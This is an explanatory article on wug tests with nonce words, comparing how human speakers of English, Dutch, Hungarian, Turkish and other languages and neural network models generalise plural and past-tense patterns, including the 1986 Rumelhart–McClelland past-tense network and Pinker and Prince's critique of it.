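# How people and neural networks extend sound patterns to made-up words

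## What a test with made-up words measures

In a wug test, people hear or read an invented word and then supply another form of it, usually its plural or past tense. Linguists and psychologists use the test to find out which sound patterns of a language its speakers extend to new words, and how readily. The test is named after the wug, a bird-like creature in psycholinguist Jean Berko's 1958 study of children's grammar. English speakers who have never heard the word call two of them "wugs". Since the 1980s, researchers have given similar tests to neural networks to see whether a network that has learned the words of a language handles new words as its speakers do.

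Linguists call a made-up word a nonce word. A few other terms come up in nearly every experiment of this kind, and all of them have simple English examples.

### Sounds, endings and counts

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. The words "fan" and "van" differ only in their first sound, so /f/ and /v/ are different phonemes of English (the slashes mark phonemes). The lips and teeth take the same position for both, but the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate during /v/ and not during /f/. This vibration is called voicing, and you can feel it with a finger on the throat. The voiced sounds /b/, /d/, /g/ and /z/ pair in the same way with the voiceless /p/, /t/, /k/ and /s/.

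The regular English plural is spelled "s" or "es" but pronounced in three ways: /s/ in "cats", /z/ in "dogs" and /əz/ in "horses". These are allomorphs, the different forms that a single ending or word can take. The last sound of the noun determines which of the three appears. As eCampusOntario's *Allomorphy* explains, speakers have to memorize plurals like "mice", "oxen" and "sheep" one by one because the sound of the singular doesn't predict them. An alternation is a change in the sound of a stem or ending that depends on its surroundings, such as the switch between /s/ and /z/ in the plural ending, or between the /f/ of "knife" and the /v/ of "knives" in the stem.

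Phonotactics covers a language's restrictions on which sounds can be next to each other in a word. No English word begins with /tl/ or /dl/, but Hebrew has "dli" (bucket). Some restrictions are looser. English has hardly any native words that begin with /pw/ or /vl/, but its speakers pronounce "pueblo" and "Vladimir" well enough (eCampusOntario, *Phonotactics and natural classes*). Experimenters who make up words have to follow these restrictions, or people may have trouble with the word itself before they get to its ending.

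Productivity is the degree to which speakers apply a pattern to new words. The "-ed" past tense is highly productive: when "google" became a verb, its past tense was "googled" from the start. Linguists use two counts to predict productivity. Token frequency is the number of times that words following a pattern occur in speech or text, while type frequency is the number of different words that follow it. English speakers use "went" constantly, so its pattern has a high token frequency, but its type frequency is one because "go" is the only verb that forms its past tense that way. Compounds such as "undergo" don't add to the type frequency. Kapatsinski (2023) explains why in *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics*, using "stand" and "understand" as an example. Someone who already knows "stood" could have predicted "understood", so "understood" adds no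 evidence about how a new verb would form its past tense.

Kapatsinski illustrates the calculation with the letter "a" in a 16-word sentence. The letter occurs eight times, so its token frequency is 8. It occurs in five different words, so its type frequency is 5. The sentence has 12 different words, so the best estimate of the chance that a new word from the same source contains an "a" is 5/12, or 42%. Repetitions don't affect this estimate because they are evidence about words the learner already knows. The estimate assumes that every known word is equally informative about the new one, which Kapatsinski thinks is false because words that resemble the new word count for more.

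### The English plural, worked through

Two checks, made in this order, determine the regular plural ending of any English noun. If the noun ends in a sibilant, one of the hissing or buzzing sounds at the ends of "bus", "buzz", "bush", "garage", "witch" and "judge", the ending is /əz/. Otherwise, the ending matches the voicing of the last sound, so it is /s/ after a voiceless consonant and /z/ after a voiced consonant or a vowel.

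Three of Berko's made-up words take different plural endings. "Wug" ends in /g/, a voiced non-sibilant, so its plural adds /z/. "Bik" ends in /k/, a voiceless non-sibilant, so it adds /s/. "Gutch" ends in the same sibilant as "witch", so it adds /əz/, giving the two-syllable "gutches". That sibilant is also voiceless, so a speaker who went by voicing alone would add /s/ to "gutch", as about 10% of the children in Berko's study did.

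A child who says "witches" may have formed it from "witch", or may have heard "witches" many times and memorized it, and the answer sounds the same either way. Testing more familiar words can't resolve this. But nobody has heard "gutches", so a child who gives it as the plural of the made-up word "gutch" must know something more general than a list of plurals. Berko made this argument in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), and every later wug test depends on it.

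"Wug" and "bik" are weaker evidence than they seem that a child knows when a plural takes /s/ and when it takes /z/. English phonotactics does not allow a word to end in /gs/ or /kz/, so a child who knew only that a plural needs some kind of "s" sound would still say "wugs" with /z/ and "biks" with /s/. After a vowel, /l/, /n/ or /r/, English allows both sounds, as in "hence" and "hens", so Berko also included "lun", "tor" and "cra". Between 79% and 86% of the children gave the right plural for these words, compared with 91% for "wug". None of them used /s/, and those who made a mistake left the word unchanged.

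### Berko's picture cards

Berko used a list of the 1,000 most frequent words in first-graders' vocabulary to see which endings children of that age would have met, and then invented words that obeyed English phonotactics. She put most of the words on 27 brightly coloured picture cards. The card for "wug" showed one animal and then two. The experimenter read a text aloud, naming the first animal, pointing out that there was now another one, and stopping after "There are two". The child supplied the missing word. Other cards tested past tenses (a man who knows how to "rick" did the same thing yesterday), possessives and a few other forms. The session took ten to fifteen minutes.

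The children were between four and seven years old. Nineteen preschoolers did the complete test and another 14 did half of the inflectional items each in a preliminary round; 61 first-graders took part as well. Twelve adults, all college graduates, answered the same questions, and Berko used their answers as the standard of correctness for most items. These are the percentages of children who gave a correct plural:

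| Plural | Regular ending | Preschoolers | First-graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| glasses (real word) | /əz/ | 75 | 99 |
| wugs | /z/ | 76 | 97 |
| luns | /z/ | 68 | 92 |
| tors | /z/ | 73 | 90 |
| cras | /z/ | 58 | 86 |
| heafs or heaves | /s/ | 79 | 80 |
| tasses | /əz/ | 28 | 39 |
| gutches | /əz/ | 28 | 38 |
| kazhes | /əz/ | 25 | 36 |
| nizzes | /əz/ | 14 | 33 |

Only about two dozen preschoolers answered each card, so one child shifts the preschool figures by roughly four points, far too little to explain the gap between "glasses" and "tasses". Berko modelled "tass" on "glass", and its plural needs the same ending. Nearly every first-grader could say "glasses", but fewer than four in ten could say "tasses". An experimenter who had tested only the real word would have concluded that six-year-olds had mastered /əz/, when they had mastered only "glasses" and, presumably, other plurals they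 had heard.

For "tass", 62% of the children wrongly left the plural unchanged, saying "one tass, two tass" with conviction. Berko inferred that they did have a rule, but a narrower one than adults have. They added /s/ or /z/ to most words but left a word unchanged if it already ended in a sibilant, as if it were already plural. Children did worst on "niz", which fits this account because the word ends in /z/, the most common plural ending. First-graders did slightly better than preschoolers on all four words ending in a sibilant, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

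A child who fails a wug test may still know the pattern, because the task itself is hard for small children. *The iPad as a Research Tool for the Understanding of English Plurals* notes that many preschoolers cannot do it at all, while in experiments that track where children look, two- and three-year-olds turn to the picture of several objects when they hear "some blickets". (They may be responding to "some" and not to the ending.) But the general difficulty of the task does not explain why the same children, looking at the same kind of card, managed "wug" and failed on "tass".

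The children's success with /əz/ also depended on what it meant. The plural "nizzes", the possessive "niz's" (for a hat that a niz owns) and the verb "nazzes" (what a man who knows how to naz does every day) all add this ending after the same sound. The children got the possessive right 49% of the time and the verb 48%, but the plural only 28%. Berko suggested that children might know more verbs than nouns ending in sibilants, or might have heard more possessives than plurals of this type, but left the question open. Scores on plurals therefore don't necessarily carry over to other endings that sound the same.

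### Where adults disagree

The 12 adults were unanimous on most of the nouns but split over "heaf". Five of them (42%) said "heaves", following "leaf" and "leaves", instead of the regular plural "heafs". Berko accepted both answers from the children, only three of whom said "heaves". Nothing in English makes either plural the right one for a made-up word, which complicates scoring both people and models.

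Berko included "bing" and "gling" in the past-tense questions because nearly all English verbs in "-ing" are irregular, as in "sing" and "sang" or "cling" and "clung". Six of the twelve adults gave "bang" or "bung" as the past of "bing", and nine gave "glang" or "glung" for "gling". One of 86 children said "bang", and the great majority of the children added the regular ending.

The adults did not extend every irregular pattern. About 19 English verbs, such as "cut" and "bet", do not change in the past tense, and Berko's "mot" would have fitted this pattern. But no adult left it unchanged, and the most common answer was "motted". The adults did extend the "-ing" pattern, which only about ten verbs follow. Berko attributed this difference to consistency, because a verb that ends in "-ing" almost always changes its vowel, whereas a verb that ends in /t/ may well be regular, like "pat" or "pit".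 This is an early sign that type frequency alone will not predict what people do, and that the behavior of the most similar known words also matters, but the evidence comes from only 12 adults and a couple of verbs per pattern.

### What a network can match

Researchers compare human speakers with two kinds of neural network. A sequence-to-sequence model converts one string of symbols into another. After training on pairs such as "walk" and "walked", it can produce a past tense for a verb that was not in its training data. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text, and researchers can test it with much the same questions they ask people.

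Engineers usually test neural networks on real words left out of the training data. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) explains that this does not work for comparing networks with people, because native speakers already know the past tense of a real verb and cannot sensibly judge how likely the alternatives are. The comparison therefore needs words that are new to both the network and the speakers. A network can resemble people in four respects on such words, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

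The least demanding task is to produce the form that most people give, such as "wugs" for "wug". *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a suitable test, in which people and language models supplied the plurals of 30 made-up words in written sentences that were identical except for the made-up word.

A model that always answered "heafs" would pass by that measure but still differ from Berko's adults, since five of the twelve said "heaves". So researchers also measure the spread of answers with production probability, which is the share of people who give a particular form, or of a model's sampled answers that match it. Among the adults, the production probability of "heaves" was 42%.

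A model also has to match the spread of people's answers for each word. Averaged over "bing" and "gling", the adults chose an irregular past 62.5% of the time. A model that did so at that rate for both verbs would match the average but miss that "gling" attracted more irregular answers than "bing". That difference comes from only three adults, so a larger experiment is needed to trust it. Kirov and Cotterell, in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), used one with 74 nonce verbs. For "rife", they compared the percentages of people who had produced "rifed" and "rofe" with the probabilities that a sequence-to-sequence model gave to the same two forms. They then checked whether the percentages and probabilities were correlated across the verbs.

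Finally, people know some patterns from real words that they do not extend to made-up ones. Berko's adults knew "cut" and "bet" but still said "motted". A network may reproduce every real verb correctly and still treat made-up verbs differently from people. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports a case from Spanish, where "poner" (to put) has an irregular stem in "pongo" (I put) and "ponga", a subjunctive form. In an earlier experiment, 107 native speakers saw two forms of an invented verb whose stem changed its last consonant, for instance from "bus-" to "but-", and then had to choose a stem to produce a third form. The paper tests transformers, the type of network used in today's large language models, on the same choice. The transformers had learned the irregular pattern of the real verbs, but none generalised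 to the invented ones as the speakers had.

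## Choosing a pattern: which alternations speakers extend and which they do not

People readily extend some sound patterns to made-up words, extend others only weakly, and ignore a few that are clearly present in their vocabulary. A network has to match people on the patterns they don't extend as well as those they do. Anyone comparing the two therefore needs at least one pattern of each kind, and needs to know the strength of the effect for each.

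The regular English plural is a poor choice for testing adults, because they rarely disagree about it and a decent network would agree with them. Patterns that hold for only some words of a given shape are more informative, because speakers have to guess about a made-up word, and their guesses show which facts about the vocabulary they have picked up.

### Matching the rate among known words

When a pattern holds for only some words, studies usually find that speakers extend it to new words at about the rate at which it holds among known words. This is called frequency matching. Suppose a language has 100 nouns of a certain shape, of which 70 change their last consonant in the plural and 30 keep it. Given 20 new nouns of that shape, a speaker who matches the rate changes the consonant in about 14, while a speaker who always picks the majority form changes it in all 20. If only 30% of the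 known nouns changed, the first speaker would change about six of the new nouns and the second would change none.

Matching produces fewer correct guesses than always picking the majority form. If the 20 nouns were real words that the speakers did not know, and 70% of them changed, always picking the majority form would be right 70% of the time and matching only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Engineers who reward a network for correct answers are therefore rewarding something slightly different from what people do.

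Tabachnick (2024), in *Hungarian speakers use morphological dependencies in inflecting novel forms*, quotes a "Law of Frequency Matching" that Hayes, Zuraw, Siptár and Londe proposed in 2009. According to this law, speakers' answers vary and, taken together, match the frequencies in the vocabulary. A group could reach 70% because every speaker sometimes changes the consonant or because seven speakers in ten always do. Tabachnick also lists exceptions to the law, including the Turkish experiment described below.

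### Dutch final consonants

Dutch consonants such as /d/ and /v/ normally lose their voicing at the end of a word. This process, called final devoicing, makes "verwijd" (widen) and "verwijt" (reproach) sound the same when said alone. The difference returns before some endings, as in the infinitives "verwijden" and "verwijten". A Dutch speaker who hears a new verb ending in a "t" sound therefore cannot know whether its other forms have a /t/ or a /d/.

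In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Ernestus and Baayen (2003) played 28 students 192 made-up one-syllable verbs, each in a phrase such as "ik tief" (I tief), and asked them to write the past tense. Dutch adds "-de" after a voiced consonant and "-te" after a voiceless one, so a student who wrote "tiefde" had taken the last consonant to be /v/, and one who wrote "tiefte" had taken it to be /f/. The table compares these choices with 1,697 real words. The figures for made-up verbs are totals of the published answers for verbs with a clearly long or short vowel. They exclude verbs with the vowels [i], [u] and [y], which behave like neither group.

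| Last consonant | Voiced in real words (%) | Voiced in made-up verbs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| p or b | 9 | 4 |
| t or d | 25 | 9 |
| s or z | 33 | 24 |
| f or v | 70 | 49 |
| ch or g (as in "lach", "dag") | 97 | 80 |

The five groups are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. This rules out some simpler explanations of the students' choices. If they had gone only by the voiceless sound, they would have written "-te" every time. If they had preferred the voiced consonants that stay voiced most reliably elsewhere in Dutch, /b/ would have ranked first, but it ranked last.

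The students chose voiced consonants less often than the real words would suggest, partly because of the mix of test verbs. In Dutch, the final consonant is almost never voiced right after a consonant like /k/ or /s/. For "t" and "s", over half the answers came from verbs of this kind, compared with fewer than a quarter of the real words. But a gap remains when words with similar endings are compared. After a long vowel, all 62 real words in the "f or v" group have /v/, and the students chose /v/ 64% of the time. After a short vowel with no other consonant in between, 10% of the real words have /v/, and the students chose it 25% of the time. Their choices therefore followed the vocabulary but were less extreme. Across all 192 verbs, the rank correlation between the students' choices and rates predicted from similar real words was 0.50.

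### Two Hungarian endings

Most Hungarian endings come in two versions, and the choice between them depends on the vowels in the word. "In the house" is "házban", with a back vowel in the ending (one made with the tongue towards the back of the mouth), while "in the garden" is "kertben", with a front vowel. Linguists call this vowel harmony. The choice is regular except in words where a back vowel is followed by one of the vowels written i, í, é or e. Some of these words take back endings, some take front ones, and some take either.

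In 2006, Hayes and Londe tested Hungarian speakers with invented nouns like "hádél". Biró and Füredi (2016), in *Non-phonological factors of phonological variation*, reproduce the story used to present this noun, in which women in the Middle Ages washed clothes with hádél, a fragrant plant that grew in the fields. Speakers had to supply the form that means "hádél had", either "hádélnak" or "hádélnek". Hayes reports in *Papers on Hungarian Vowel Harmony* that they reproduced the statistical pattern of real words, in which the choice depends on the height of the last vowel (how close the tongue is to the roof of the mouth) and on how many in-between vowels, like "é", follow the back vowel.

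The match was not exact. In the test, nouns ending in the "i" type took back endings more often than those with "é", but in counts from Google the order was reversed. Hayes and Londe thought the Google data were probably wrong and fitted their grammar to the test. Rebrus and Torkenczy (2015) object that this grammar also leaves out any effect of the vowels further from the ending. Anyone scoring a network on Hungarian has to decide in advance whether to use the test or the web counts as the standard, because a network trained on web text could learn the web's order and score lower when compared with speakers.

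Hungarian speakers have to memorise which nouns take a "j" in the possessive. "Pár" (pair) becomes "párja" (his or her pair), but "kár" (damage) becomes "kára" (his or her damage). The sounds of the noun give some guidance. For instance, nouns ending in a sibilant almost never take the "j", while nouns ending in /t/ or /d/ usually do. The plural is also a clue. Most back-vowel nouns form their plural in "-ok", but a small class has "-ak", such as "gyár" (factory), plural "gyárak", and nouns in this class mostly lack the "j".

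Tabachnick recruited 91 monolingual Hungarian speakers, excluded one for careless answers, and tested the rest on 81 made-up nouns, 57 of which could show the effect of the plural. Participants read a sentence containing a noun and its plural, for example "lufan" with either the regular plural "lufanok" or the rarer "lufanak", and then chose the noun's possessive in a second sentence. They chose the "j" form 58.1% of the time after a regular plural and 53.1% of the time after the rarer one. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the sounds of the nouns can't explain it because the same nouns appeared with both plurals. Tabachnick (2023) reports that Czech and Russian speakers also use one form of a new word to choose another.

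The effect of the noun's sounds was much larger, but again flatter than in the vocabulary. Tabachnick worked with log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a noun takes the "j" divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a noun with a regular plural, the fitted equation is:

log odds in the experiment = 0.77 + 0.38 × log odds predicted from real nouns

A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would mean a perfect match. With the fitted values, a noun with a 90% chance of taking the "j" based on the vocabulary takes it about 83% of the time in the experiment, and a noun with a 10% chance takes it about 48% of the time. One invented noun, "jös", ends in a sibilant and should take the "j" less than once in a thousand times based on the vocabulary, but participants gave it the "j" in six of 36 trials with a regular plural.

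Some of this flattening may come from the method. Tabachnick points out that showing people two forms and asking them to choose makes the unlikely one more tempting than it would be in speech. But the Dutch students wrote their own answers and still flattened the pattern, so the method probably doesn't explain all of the flattening.

### A Turkish regularity that speakers ignore

In Turkish, many nouns that end in a voiceless consonant change it to a voiced one when a vowel follows. "Cep" (pocket) becomes "cebi" (his or her pocket), but "top" (ball) keeps its "p" in "topu". (A "k" after a vowel disappears instead.) Becker, Ketrez and Nevins (2011), in *The Surfeit of the Stimulus*, analysed 3,002 nouns from an electronic dictionary and found that word length and the last consonant both predict the change. Around 60% of nouns with two or more syllables change, while most one-syllable nouns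 don't. The change affects 20% of nouns ending in "t" but 63% of those ending in "ç", the sound at the end of "church".

The vowel before the last consonant also helps predict whether a noun changes. Nouns change more often when that vowel is high, such as /i/ or /u/, than when it is lower, and more often when it is back than when it is front. For nouns ending in "ç", the difference between back and front vowels is about 30%. On its own, vowel height predicts the change better than word length does, but the two are about equally useful once the last consonant is taken into account.

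Becker and colleagues then tested 24 adult speakers living in the United States on 72 made-up nouns covering the combinations of length, consonant and vowel. Participants saw a noun such as "fet" on the screen, heard both "feti" and "fedi", and pressed a key to choose. Their choices depended on word length and the last consonant, much as in the dictionary. The vowel made no detectable difference. For nouns ending in "ç", which show the strongest back-vowel effect in the dictionary, the choices tended slightly in the opposite direction.

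The experiment could have missed a weak effect of vowel height, because only 12 of the nouns ended in "ç", which makes 288 choices in all. Belth (2025), in *A Learning Based Account of Turkish Laryngeal Alternations*, fitted two statistical models to the same dictionary and compared their predictions with the speakers' choices. The correlation was 0.82 for the model without vowels and 0.80 for the model with them. The difference is small, and Belth allows that the speakers may have been slightly sensitive to the vowel. But they clearly used word length, even though it is no better a guide than vowel height in the dictionary, so the difference in how they treated the two still needs explaining.

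### Patterns without exceptions that still don't carry over

The Turkish change was already unpredictable, which may be why speakers missed one of the clues. The results for Japanese verbs are harder to explain. The past tense of "kaku" (write) is "kaita" and that of "yomu" (read) is "yonda", and nearly every verb with the same last consonant behaves the same way. Adults get real verbs right without thinking. But when Timothy Vance asked adults for forms of invented verbs, in work that includes *A new experimental study of Japanese verb morphology* (1991), they often departed from the regular pattern, even though frequency matching would predict close to 100% regular answers.

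Something similar happens with tones in Taiwanese, where the pitch of a syllable distinguishes words. Most syllables change their tone when another syllable follows in the same phrase, which is called tone sandhi. The main changes form a circle in which high becomes mid, mid becomes low, low becomes high falling, and high falling becomes high. Speakers make these changes in real words all the time, but experiments since Hsieh's in 1970 have found that they make them much less reliably in made-up ones.

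Jie Zhang, Yuwen Lai and Craig Sailor (2011) found in *Modeling Taiwanese speakers' knowledge of tone sandhi in reduplication* that speakers extended the change affecting rising tones to made-up words better than they extended the tone circle, a set of changes in which each tone is replaced by another in the set. Taiwanese doesn't allow a rising tone before another syllable, so speakers have a reason to change it. They have no such reason to apply the circle, because each tone it removes from one word appears in another. One explanation is that speakers store both versions of the syllables they know and have little need for a rule.

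Both cases are good tests of a neural network, because a network could easily extend the Japanese past tense to made-up verbs far more regularly than Japanese adults do.

### German children and adults

Productivity can also change with age. In German, the final consonant of some nouns changes voicing in the plural, as in "Berg" (mountain), which ends in /k/, and "Berge", which has /g/. Some nouns also change their vowel, as in "Kuh" (cow) and "Kühe". In *Developing biases*, van de Vijver and Baer-Henney (2014) counted how often each change happens in nouns that could undergo it. In newspaper text, the rates were 22% for voicing and 23% for vowels, and in speech to a child they were 26% and 30%. If frequency alone mattered, speakers should extend the two changes about equally.

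Researchers asked 20 five-year-olds, 20 seven-year-olds and 20 adults for the plurals of 39 made-up nouns. The five-year-olds voiced the last consonant in 32% of the plurals where they could have, the seven-year-olds in 21% and the adults in 17%. The vowel change became more common with age, rising from 1.6% in five-year-olds to 5.1% in seven-year-olds and 10.8% in adults.

Part of the rise in vowel changes with age comes from how the answers were counted. The vowel percentages include answers in which the speaker just repeated the noun, while the voicing percentages leave them out. Five-year-olds repeated the noun 69% of the time, and adults 12%. If these answers were spread evenly over the nouns, leaving them out would give vowel changes of roughly 5%, 8% and 12%. This is still an increase, and the voicing change remains more common at every age.

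Van de Vijver and Baer-Henney attribute the difference between children and adults to the knowledge each group can use. Voicing a consonant between vowels makes it easier to pronounce, whereas the German vowel change is left over from an older process and has no such benefit today. Children know few words but have plenty of practice in speaking and listening, so they rely on what is easy to say. Adults can rely on a larger vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but the voicing change also happens right next to the ending and the vowel change usually doesn't, so a child who attended only to the end of the word would give similar answers.

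### Natural patterns or simple ones

Becker and colleagues think that Turkish speakers miss the vowel regularity because it falls outside a universal set of possible interactions between sounds, which limits the regularities speakers notice. They know of no language in which a vowel determines whether a neighbouring consonant is voiced. They leave open whether the set is innate or whether learners work it out. The set allows for effects of word length because in many languages the first syllable of a word is protected from change, and in a one-syllable noun the last consonant is in the first syllable.

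Among real English nouns, the change seen in "leaf" and "leaves" affects one-syllable words more than longer words stressed on the last syllable, the reverse of what first-syllable protection would predict. *Asymmetries in Generalizing Alternations to and from Initial Syllables* (Becker, Nevins and Levine, 2012) reports a wug test in which English speakers changed made-up one-syllable words no more than the longer ones. Turkish speakers do use word length, but the Turkish pattern runs in the common direction, protecting first syllables.

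Experiments with real languages can't control what people have heard over a lifetime. To avoid this problem, Colin Wilson taught adults an invented word game in 2006 in which /k/ turned into the "ch" of "church" before certain vowels, and /g/ into the "j" of "judge". One group learned the change before /i/ and another before /e/. The people taught with /e/ extended it to /i/, but those taught with /i/ mostly did not extend it to /e/. Wilson's explanation was that /k/ already sounds more like "ch" before /i/ than before /e/, so learners who accept the bigger change before /e/ will also accept the smaller one before /i/. Evidence and simplicity don't explain the difference, because both groups had the same amount of evidence and "before /i/" is no simpler a condition than "before /e/".

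Elliott Moreton and Joe Pater doubted that results like this were typical. In *Structure and substance in artificial-phonology learning* (2012), they reviewed experiments that taught invented languages and concluded that simplicity had a much more dependable effect than phonetic naturalness. They call a pattern simple if it can be stated using few properties of sounds. The phrase "voiceless stops" describes /p/, /t/ and /k/, but no phrase that short describes just /p/, /d/ and /k/. In a study that Becker and colleagues cite, infants learned a pattern involving the first group better than one involving the second. That could be because the first group is more natural or because it is simpler, and much of the evidence is ambiguous in the same way.

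In an earlier experiment, Baer-Henney and van de Vijver taught people one invented language in which the vowel of the plural ending copied the stem vowel's backness, and another in which the ending's backness depended on whether the stem vowel was lax, like the vowel of "bit" as opposed to "beat". People learned both patterns when plurals made up half the input, but they extended the copying pattern more when plurals made up only a quarter. Here too, the difference could come from copying's phonetic basis, which the other pattern lacks, or from its simplicity, since it involves one property instead of two. A preference for simplicity could also explain the Turkish vowel result, because that regularity links two unrelated properties. The contrast between Turkish and English word length is harder to explain this way, since the pattern is equally simple in either direction, though English has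 only a small number of nouns like "leaf" to learn from.

Evidence from Hungarian counts against an outright ban on unnatural patterns. Among nouns with unpredictable harmony, those ending in /p/ or /b/ tend to take endings with front vowels, for no known phonetic reason. Hayes, Zuraw, Siptár and Londe (2009) found that speakers extend this pattern to made-up nouns, with tentative signs that they give such patterns less weight than natural ones of the same strength. Forró and Kálmán dispute that these are general patterns. They argue that many separate influences each affect a small group of nouns, and that speakers go by analogy with similar words. On balance, speakers seem more likely to favour natural patterns than to ignore unnatural ones entirely, but the Hungarian evidence for unequal weighting is weak, and the Turkish evidence that speakers give unnatural patterns no weight comes from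 24 people.

Belth suggests that the Turkish result can be explained without naturalness or a general preference for simplicity. In this account, a learner starts at the consonant that changes, also considers the overall shape of the word, and looks further away only if the rules found so far have too many exceptions. Word length and the last consonant work well enough for Turkish learners that they rarely get as far as the vowel. Belth simulated 24 such learners, each with a vocabulary of around 10,000 nouns, and their choices correlated with those of the real speakers at 0.83. This is about the same as the 0.82 for the model that excluded vowels altogether, but it shows that the result can arise without excluding them. The simulated learners could use the vowel, and sometimes did, in rules that covered less than 1% of the nouns.

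What a network would need in order to match people depends on which explanation is right. If people prefer phonetically natural patterns, a network that reads phonemes as arbitrary symbols lacks the relevant information, because the symbols don't show that /k/ sounds more like "ch" before /i/. It would need recordings, a description of how each sound is made and heard, or a built-in bias against unnatural patterns. Training on more words would not help and might hurt, since the words contain the Turkish vowel regularity. If people prefer simple patterns, a list of each sound's properties could be enough, as long as training favours rules that use few of them. Belth's account would require a network that stops searching for rules once the ones it has are good enough, whereas ordinary training favours any regularity that reduces errors.

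A researcher can test for all of these without first deciding who is right, by measuring how strongly people and the network each extend a pattern relative to its strength in the vocabulary. In Tabachnick's experiment, the sounds of the noun had 38% of the effect that they have among real nouns, while the plural had 12%. Part of that difference probably comes from the task, since participants often treated a noun with the rare plural as a regular one in the next sentence. The network should therefore do the same task before its figures are compared with people's. If it weakened both effects equally, it could come close to people's overall rate of "j" forms while still weighting the plural about three times as heavily as they do.

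## Two opposed accounts: a single network, or rules plus memory

For nearly thirty years after Berko's study, most linguists and psychologists took answers like "gutches" as evidence that children know a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland offered another explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). Their neural network contained no rules, yet it produced correct past tenses for most of the regular verbs it had not been trained on. They compared this to the regular shape of a honeycomb, which arises only because balls of wax press against each other.

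If a network can form new past tenses without a rule, a person's success on "wug" no longer shows that the person has a rule. Researchers needed made-up words for which a rule and a network would produce different past tenses.

### The 1986 network

The network's input was an unordered set of 460 units, each either on or off, so Rumelhart and McClelland had to convert each word's sequence of sounds into a set of properties. They first cut the word into overlapping groups of three, with # marking the edge of the word. For example, "cat" became #ca, cat and at#. Because the more than 45,000 possible groups were too many for the computers of the time, they replaced each group with 16 coarser descriptions, such as "a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth". Each unit stood for one description. They also switched on most of the units for similar descriptions,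 to help the network apply what it learned from one verb to another.

Another 460 units represented the past tense in the same way. Every input unit had a connection to every output unit, which makes 211,600 connections, and each connection had a weight that started at zero. Given a verb, an output unit added up the weights of its connections from the input units that were on. The higher this total was relative to the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit was to turn on:

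probability of turning on = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold) / T))

T controls how random the units are. If T is 15, a unit turns on about 95% of the time when its total is 45 above its threshold, and about 5% of the time when its total is 45 below.

During training, a program compared each output unit with the correct past tense and changed nothing if the unit was right. If the unit was off and should have been on, the program added 1 to the weight of each connection from an active input unit and subtracted 1 from the output unit's threshold. If the unit was on and should have been off, the program did the reverse.

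All verbs share the same weights, so a common pattern can temporarily overwhelm an exception. Rumelhart and McClelland showed this with a miniature network that had eight input and eight output units. They first trained it on one regular example and one exception, and after 20 passes each unit was right about 90% of the time. They then added 16 more regular examples, and within ten passes the network was treating the exception as regular. After 500 passes it got all 18 right nearly every time.

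The full network was first trained on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, such as "come" and "give". After ten passes, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network for another 190 passes. Until about the 30th pass, regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the irregular forms it had already learned. By the end, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Children similarly say "came" at first, then sometimes "comed", and later "came" again.

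Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training set. A separate program turned the active output units into strings of sounds and gave each string a strength between 0 and 1, with those of at least 0.2 counting as answers. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the only answer was the correct past tense. For another 12, the correct form appeared beside a wrong one, as with "sipped" and "sepped". Six verbs had only wrong answers, and six, including "jump" and "warm", had no answer. The network therefore got 67% of the regular verbs right, or 83% if verbs with both a correct and a wrong answer are included. It regularised most of the 14 irregular verbs, as in "catched" and "digged", but "wept" and "clung" were also among its answers.

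Some of the network's wrong answers were strange, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Rumelhart and McClelland agreed that people were unlikely to say these. But they pointed out that the children in Berko's study gave regular past tenses for made-up verbs only 51% of the time, so children do not apply a rule perfectly either.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince argued that the network was an inaccurate model of both English and how children learn it. Their objections differ in how far they apply to other networks.

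The 1986 network coded each word as a set of three-sound groups, which loses some information about the order of sounds. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain the same groups, so the network represented them identically. "Slit" and "silt" have no groups in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds. Such swaps are common in the history of languages. English "bird", for example, was once "brid". A network that processes sounds in order avoids these problems. Pinker and Prince also noted that the 1986 network could learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to repeat them, though no language forms words this way. A better code does not necessarily solve that problem, because a network that can learn almost any pattern does not explain why languages avoid some of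 them.

Pinker and Prince traced answers like "membled" partly to the network's lack of a symbol for "stem". A rule can copy the whole stem and add an ending, but the network had to rebuild every sound of the verb from connections it had learned with other verbs. The problem persisted after the 1986 design. *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (Prasada and Pinker, 1993) describes a 1991 network by Egedi and Sproat with an extra layer of units and a more realistic code for sounds. It gave correct past tenses for 62% of new regular verbs but badly distorted 25%, for instance turning "yield" into "rilt". Also in 1991, MacWhinney and Leinbach avoided such distortions by adding fixed connections that copied the stem. A network therefore needs some reliable way to copy, but it may be able to learn one. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, modern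 sequence-to-sequence models overcome most of Pinker and Prince's 1988 objections.

The training schedule weakens the network's account of children's errors. Regular verbs made up 20% of the training set for the first ten passes and 80% from the 11th, which is when the network began to rate forms like "gived" above forms like "gave". Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that they had exaggerated the change, but argued that children's vocabularies do grow very suddenly at some point. Pinker and Prince called this explanation "demonstrably incorrect". Their objection applies to any network that needs such a jump to reproduce children's errors, but it matters less for comparisons with adults, which use the fully trained network.

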